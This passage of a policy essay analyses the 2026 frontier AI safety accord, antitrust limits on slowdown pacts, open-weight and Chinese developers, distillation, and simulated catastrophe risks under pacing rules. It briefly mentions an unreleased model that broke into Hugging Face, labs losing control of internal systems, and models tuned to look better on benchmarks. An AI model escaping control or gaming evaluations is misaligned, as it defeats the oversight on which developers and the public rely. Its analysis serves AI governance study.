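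The other signatories have done less in public. By late November, Google had released its Gemini 4 models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also had new leading models. The accord may still have had an effect, since companies start work on a model long before its release. But it gave them no reason to hold back a model that passed their own checks.

Amodei's third step has probably made the least progress. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But the two countries are setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

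### How well the theory fits

If the small-coalition paradox applies to AI developers, an agreement that almost all of them sign should require little. The accord fits this prediction closely. It has no law or fines behind it, and all five of the largest Western developers signed it, including two that had avoided earlier pacts. xAI had not joined the White House commitments of 2023, and Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which is backed by a law and fines.

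The accord also includes several measures that some of the companies had already adopted or promised. All five developers had published safety frameworks with some internal controls, and Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The board committee may have been new to some of the companies. These measures are unlikely to slow the race. In Gan's model, the pace depends on how many labs compete, how much they gain by finishing first and how much of the shared danger each takes into account, and audits don't directly change any of these.

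The full list of signatures also has a more favourable explanation. If an accident at one company makes the public distrust all of them, public trust is close to a weakest-link good, and no company gains by cutting corners. The accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. An agreement on audits could therefore be stable because its members want the same thing, and not only because it requires little of them. This reasoning applies to preventing embarrassing accidents but not to slowing development, because a developer that moves faster takes customers from the others.

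Nvidia signed the accord, but the accord puts no conditions on whom it sells chips to. Such conditions might have made its signature matter more than any other, because a chip maker could refuse to supply developers that ignore a pact. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own enough chips for a very large training run, didn't sign. A pact that limited the speed of AI development would probably need them, but their absence matters little while the accord only covers each company's internal controls.

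### Whether audits could lead to a deeper pact

The best argument for the accord is that inspection has to be in place before companies can agree to any meaningful limit on how fast they develop AI. No company would accept a limit if it couldn't tell whether its rivals were keeping to it. Outside auditors who already know each company's systems could make such a limit possible later, even if they don't slow anyone down now.

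The theory partly supports this argument. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep pacing only if each learns quickly enough that the other has started to race, and an evaluator inside the company could cut that delay from months to days. With the rough payoffs derived earlier from Gan's figures, inspectors would need to catch only about half of all secret breaches in time to deter two, three or four labs from cheating, assuming that the labs all race once they discover a breach.

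As written, however, the accord would not help a rival find out whether Anthropic, for example, is secretly speeding up. The auditors check whether a company's controls work, not how fast its models are improving, and they report only to a committee of that company's own board. Amodei's embedded evaluators would come closer to what a pact requires, because their job includes checking whether a company keeps its commitments.

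With access to internal data, METR estimated in a November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A limit on speed would require this kind of figure. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster.

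This problem may be hard to avoid in a race, because the details that would convince a rival are often the ones that would help it. Evaluators can partly avoid this by publishing only their conclusions. Rivals then have to trust those conclusions, so it matters a great deal who the evaluators are and who pays them.

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees this as a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the criticism seems fair, because a company that can choose and replace its auditor can look for a lenient one. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, similarly doubts whether Anthropic's embedded evaluators will provide meaningful oversight.

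The accord could still become the basis for deeper cooperation, but it would need an agreed limit for the auditors to check and a way for them to report their findings to the other companies or a government. Pachocki's caps could supply the limit, and Amodei's evaluators could do the checking. The regular meetings that the companies agreed to hold would be the natural place to combine the two proposals, if competition law allows it.

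### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Competition law is especially strict about agreements between rivals to limit supply, and an agreement to slow AI development looks like one. Customers would get a weaker model this year than they would if the companies competed, and the companies could save money on training.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the four companies whose leaders had written or endorsed it. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

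US courts generally want evidence of an agreement, not just of similar behaviour, so the subscribers will have to show that the four endorsements were part of one. The small number of companies makes a safety pact easier to reach, but it also helps the subscribers' case. A court may find a shared plan more plausible when the heads of four of the five largest developers praise the same essay within hours than when the heads of fifty small firms praise it. A plan among so few companies would also be more likely to work. In laboratory markets, pairs of sellers often manage to restrict output without communicating.

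Antitrust law also discourages companies from promising to hold back only while rivals do the same. Such promises can keep a small pact together, but between competitors they are very close to an agreement. A company faces less legal risk if it acts alone or asks the government for a law, since US law generally allows competitors to lobby together. This could be another reason why so few of the 2026 statements contain conditional offers.

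Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the companies hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work needn't wait for one, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that he was also unwilling to wait for Congress. Amodei and Altman may have had different work in mind. A developer can admit evaluators, publish its findings and slow its own training without consulting anyone, but the common caps that OpenAI proposed in November require competitors to agree on how good their products may become.

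A US antitrust waiver wouldn't suspend European competition law, and as Constantin notes, there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. The US waiver would also only allow the companies to talk, and they would still need a reason to keep any agreement. Experiments with sellers suggest that talking alone helps, though, especially in medium-sized groups.

Opponents suspect that the companies want the waiver for other purposes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest another way to organize safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

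The companies would learn from guidance which talks the authorities intend to tolerate, and that may be enough for them to share test results. Guidance wouldn't stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing, so a cautious company might still refuse to discuss caps. The companies would be safest if a government set the limit itself, because they wouldn't need to agree on one among themselves. The limit also wouldn't have to be self-enforcing.

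### Regulatory capture and self-regulation

Some critics of the companies' proposals think the companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Others think the companies are offering to police themselves in order to avoid regulation.

The first charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks made it in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that damage start-ups. Trent similarly describes slowing the frontier as a "moat". The argument has some force, because audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost much the same for a small developer as for a large one. The expense would be negligible for Anthropic, which spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, but it might be significant for a start-up. A slowdown would also benefit whichever company was in front.

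Amodei's essays acknowledge the accusation, but some of his proposals fit it poorly. A limit on speed restrains the leaders most and helps those behind catch up, so it is a strange way for a leader to protect its position. A company seeking protection would probably also want a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei instead argues that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from liability.

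Self-interest probably played some part, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits that firms support for selfish reasons still make everyone safer. The charge of capture is therefore more useful for judging individual rules than for rejecting all of them. For example, a rule that applied only to developers above a certain level of spending or capability would do little harm to start-ups.

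The objection from the other side is that the companies should not be trusted to restrain themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf's own summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay the sale. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

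Amodei justifies embedded evaluators partly by pointing to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf's most important argument is that these supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who is there at the company's invitation can report a problem but can't make anyone fix it, and the company can end the arrangement.

Karpf's view that penalties matter fits the theory. But he and Amodei disagree less than the title of his article suggests. In the first essay, Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and the second is largely an outline for a law. They differ mainly on whether voluntary steps help in the meantime. Such steps can give legislators something tested to copy, as the earlier safety frameworks did. They can also make a law seem unnecessary, and Sacks's reaction to the accord suggests that this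 risk is real.

For now, the White House prefers the voluntary approach. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Democrats' victories in the November elections may lead Congress to try again, and some senators are discussing a special committee on AI. Trump has opposed broad limits on AI development and could veto a bill that imposed them.

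## Open-weight and Chinese developers outside the pact

A US law could bind every developer in the United States, but it wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, or anyone who has already downloaded their models. How long the American companies can slow down without losing their lead depends on how far behind these outsiders are and how much of their progress comes from the American companies.

### Who is outside

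The outsiders closest to the frontier are Chinese. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot (Kimi) and DeepSeek were all within about a year of the frontier. None of the four signed the White House accord, and only Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. All four publish the weights of many of their models, as part of what Stewart (2026) calls a "heavily open-weight ecosystem" in *The Epoch Brief*.

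Some developers outside the pact are Western. Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models, signed in Seoul but not in Washington. Amazon joined the White House commitments of 2023 but not the accord of 2026, and now has an open-weight model, Ergo. Both companies are subject to American or European law, so they are a smaller problem for a pact than the Chinese companies.

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it published R1, a model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many maths and coding tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. By August 2026, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing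 over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March.

R1 was mainly a warning about future competition, but the 2026 models already compete for the customers of any company that slows down. The business stealing that drives the race among American labs therefore now involves outsiders too.

### How far behind they are

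The usual way to measure the lag is to find when the frontier first reached an outsider's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones, for releases since 2024. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, does the same with an index of cybersecurity skills. Other estimates compare scores instead of dates. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports one by Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure.

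| What is compared | Date | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese and American models, Epoch AI | average since 2023 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo and proprietary models | December 2026 | 177 days |
| Chinese and American models, Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
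| Chinese and American models, China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |

Percentage differences in test scores are the least useful measure for judging a pact, because they don't measure how long an outsider would need to catch up. An outsider that scores 90% on a test when the leader scores 93% could take a year to close the gap if the last few questions are much harder than the rest.

The estimates of how many months Chinese models trail differ partly because they cover different skills. In June, an earlier version of GLM topped a global ranking for coding agents while Chinese models still trailed overall. The choice of tests matters even within one skill. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all years, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once most models do well on an old test, it no longer separates the leaders from the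 rest.

An outsider's lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day the outsider releases a model and grows by a day every day until the next release. If a developer is three months behind at each release and releases every four months, its lag ranges from three to seven months. Raschka's 93 days is the lag on release day, so it's compatible with a longer average.

All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If the leaders test a new model for three months before releasing it and the outsiders test theirs for one, the true lag is two months longer than the public one. An outsider that tunes its model to do well on benchmarks also looks closer to the leaders than it is.

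Six months seems a reasonable working figure, but the leaders now progress further in that time than they used to. They gain 7 points on Epoch's index in six months at the long-run rate, and about 16 at their pace between June and November 2026.

### What a six-month lead allows

Suppose outsiders make one month of progress every month, while the members of a pact slow to a fraction s of that speed. The members' lead of L months shrinks by 1 − s months each month and is gone after L/(1 − s) months. By then the members have made sL/(1 − s) months of progress, L months less than they would have made at full speed. So the lead determines the total delay, and the members' speed only determines how long the lead lasts.

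| Members' speed | Lead of 3 months lasts | Lead of 6 months lasts | Lead of 18 months lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| Half speed | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
| Three quarters | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
| Nine tenths | 2.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| **Total delay** | **3 months** | **6 months** | **1.5 years** |

Amodei accepts the same limit. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes the September essay as saying that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and a six-month lead provides only a quarter to a half of that.

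Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the US and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping Chinese developers from copying American models and evading chip controls. Its chief executive now wants a delay of the same length. The company's calls for slower development and stricter chip controls are therefore more consistent than they first appear, although the controls would also hurt its competitors.

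The calculation assumes that both sides are equally fast at full speed. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the American companies could be much faster, because the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which by Parrack's estimate might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could then slow to 53% of its full speed and still match the Chinese lab's pace indefinitely.

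Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips. If one American lab had 3.5 times as much computing power as each of four equal Chinese labs, the four together would have slightly more than the American lab. Chips also reach China illegally. Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.

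It is unclear why the American lead isn't already growing, given how many more chips American labs have. Following takes fewer resources than leading, and Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently. They may also be getting much of their progress from the companies they follow.

### Outsiders who learn from the leaders

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The smaller models became much better at reasoning without going through R1's expensive training.

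A company can do the same with a rival's closed model by asking it a great many questions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Decoder. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum have also condemned the practice. By July, Anthropic was saying distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap rapidly (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

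These accusations come from a competitor that wants stricter controls. Even if they are accurate, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

Outsiders also learn from the leaders' papers, products and former employees. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between an outsider and the leaders each month. An outsider's speed is then a + δG, where a is the progress it makes through its own research, G is the gap and δ is the share that diffusion closes. If the leaders slow down, the gap narrows, so the outsider has less to learn and slows down too.

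The next table applies the simplest version of this formula to a six-month lead, assuming the outsider was keeping pace before the leaders slowed down.

| Share of the outsider's progress that came from the leaders | Lead lasts if the leaders stop | Lead lasts at half speed | Slowest speed at which the leaders are never overtaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 months | 12 months | 100% |
| 25% | 7 months | 17 months | 75% |
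| 50% | 8 months | forever, but shrinks towards zero | 50% |
| 80% | 12 months | forever, but shrinks to about 2 months | 20% |

The first row repeats the earlier calculation. In the last row, the leaders can run at half speed indefinitely, and after a year they are still ahead by three months of full-speed progress. The limit Amodei describes is strict only if outsiders would progress just as fast without the leaders.

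Gan's main scenario is close to the last row, with 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. Nobody has measured this share, and Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. If the raw lead were eight months and the catch-up time the same, the share would be 58%.

If diffusion matters this much, keeping secrets lengthens the lead more than restricting chips does. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Theft is more dangerous still, because a country that steals the best model's weights closes the whole gap at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft is possible, and counts time to improve security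 among the benefits of slowing down.

The essay *America First* takes the argument furthest, suggesting that if foreign models depend heavily on American ones, an agreement among American labs alone might slow the whole world and preserve their lead. It presents this as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That would be hard to measure while several leading developers keep releasing models, because an outsider can learn from any that hasn't slowed down.

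The essay also points out that companies could slow their releases without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. Outsiders would then have less to copy, and the real lead would grow. Holding models back protects a lead and reduces misuse by customers, but it does little to prevent companies from losing control of systems they use internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unreleased.

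### How much safety survives a racing outsider

Gan also simulates a country that slows down while a follower six months behind keeps racing. The common rule lowered the chance of catastrophe to 6% when American labs had no foreign rival, but in this scenario they would lose their lead after about 14 months under the same rule.

The best constant pace that preserves the lead uses 2.5% of computing power for capability research instead of 0.06%. At that pace, the chance of a catastrophe in either country is 57%, compared with 80% if both race. More than half of the 57% comes from the follower's own systems, which no agreement among American labs can make safe.

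In the main scenario, using the lead early is safer than saving it until models are more dangerous. A rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it applies mostly near the end, when the follower can catch up with highly dangerous models of its own. A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, lowers the chance to 29%. If AI develops more slowly, with a takeoff lasting 36 months instead of 18, the best time to begin the pause is about month 15.

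These results also assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other country's systems as well as its own, an ability that makes its lead much more valuable. If it can't, the same 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%.

Losing the lead for a while may be less serious than it sounds. In one simulation, the leader pauses for three years and the follower doesn't. The follower passes the leader but then has nobody to learn from, and the leader still finishes first, in month 40. The danger during that interval depends on what the follower can do with a better model. Bauschard similarly points out that a "lead in AI" could refer to benchmarks, cyberattacks, drones or factories. A small advantage on a benchmark matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't defend against.

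### What a published model changes

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights, and users can then train the safeguards away. For dangers that come from misuse, each release therefore adds thousands of people outside the pact whose behaviour matters, even if only a handful of developers need to sign it.

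The open-weight model GLM 5.3 has already turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Lee (2026), *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so after a closed model first gains a skill, defenders have about half a year before anybody can run a model with that skill unsupervised.

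A person who downloads Kimi can misuse it but can't train its successor, which takes an enormous number of chips. A release therefore greatly increases the number of people who could misuse today's capabilities, but adds few who could build something more dangerous. This distinction will weaken as AI does more of AI research, because a strong open-weight model can then do some of that research for anyone with enough chips.

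A pact among the leaders can still help against misuse if open-weight developers stay a fixed time behind the frontier, because delaying a dangerous capability at the frontier then also delays its release in models anyone can download. If open-weight developers progress independently, the pact doesn't change when the public gets the capability.

Some outsiders publish their models partly because they distrust the leaders. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants everyone to have frontier AI "in an open and cheap way" and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu writes that slowing down alone would be pointless because other companies would build the same models. American employees gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, but someone who fears a permanent American lead is unlikely to accept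 a pact designed to preserve it.

### If every lab published its findings

Openness could also slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers an ideal case in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, so that they all work from a shared frontier.

Suppose one of three labs does enough extra research to finish three months earlier. If it keeps its findings private, it gains three months and better odds of winning the prize. The total danger rises a third as much as it would if all three labs finished three months earlier. If it publishes, the benefit is split among the three labs, and each finishes one month earlier. The danger rises by the same amount as if the lab had kept its findings private, but the lab gains only one month and no advantage over its rivals.

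Immediate publication removes both reasons for racing. No lab can get ahead, and each lab weighs every month it gains against the full danger of gaining it. In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. If the prize didn't depend on speed but findings stayed private, they would use 0.33%. With immediate publication they use 0.06%, the same as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

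Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal:

- A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does.
- Research that a lab keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Today's open-weight releases are also far from the ideal because a developer that publishes a finished model usually withholds much of its training data and its failed experiments. The leading American labs publish even less. As long as one lab can read everyone else's findings without sharing its own, their openness helps it get ahead.

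Slowing down by publishing everything also conflicts with relying on a lead, because members would need to keep their findings secret to preserve that lead. In principle, Chinese labs could publish everything too, and the same reasoning would then apply to all labs. But checking that no lab anywhere is withholding findings would be at least as difficult as checking that none is training too fast.

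### Whether two governments could replace the companies

If the American and Chinese governments could each hold their own developers to an agreement, the game would have two players instead of about ten, and neither could free-ride on a pact among the others. The two governments are also well placed to enforce an agreement, because 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI data cited by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

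The remaining 18% would still be enough for more than a dozen training runs like Grok 4's at once. A third country could afford one, although American companies own some of these chips and could refuse to rent them out.

The most concrete step so far is the hotline for reporting AI incidents. It should be easy to maintain, because both governments want to know quickly if an AI system is out of control, and neither gains much by leaving the other uninformed. But a government that was secretly training a more capable model wouldn't use the hotline to report it. IFP, an American policy research organization, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, which would be closer to what a pact needs.

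China's draft export controls of October 2026 show that its government is willing to regulate what its developers send abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes controls on 23 technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters. But the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It also restricts exports rather than development, so in this form it wouldn't slow Chinese developers or stop them from publishing their models.

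American chip controls are a bigger obstacle to an agreement. In his first essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and the machines for making them out of China, and to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, another state outlet, quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

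In the second essay, Amodei still wants the US to seek cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls". These controls differ from the penalties that the treaty literature describes as effective. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining the protocol, but China would face the chip controls whether or not it cooperated. The controls therefore lengthen the American lead without giving China a reason to sign. If the US instead offered chips as a reward for signing, China could use them to catch up faster if it cheated.

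Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to AGI. A larger expected American lead could strengthen that temptation.

Even a signed agreement might not last. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, growing stocks of chips make inspections too expensive after about 19 months. This falls to 11 months if there is a two-month delay in restarting development after a cheater is caught, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. It rises to more than 25 months with a verified promise that both countries will do equally good safety research, because cooperation then becomes more valuable to both. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, calls for a five-year pause.

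The perceived danger of a race also matters, and greater fear can make the agreement harder to sustain. The 19 months assume that a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the governments instead believed the 80% from Gan's simulations, a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart wouldn't be believable, so inspections alone couldn't deter cheating. A race would become survivable enough for the threat to work only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10 the inspections would cost too much. If the governments put the risk at only 28%, they would gain too little from cooperating to pay for inspections for long, and the agreement would fail almost immediately unless monitoring became cheaper.
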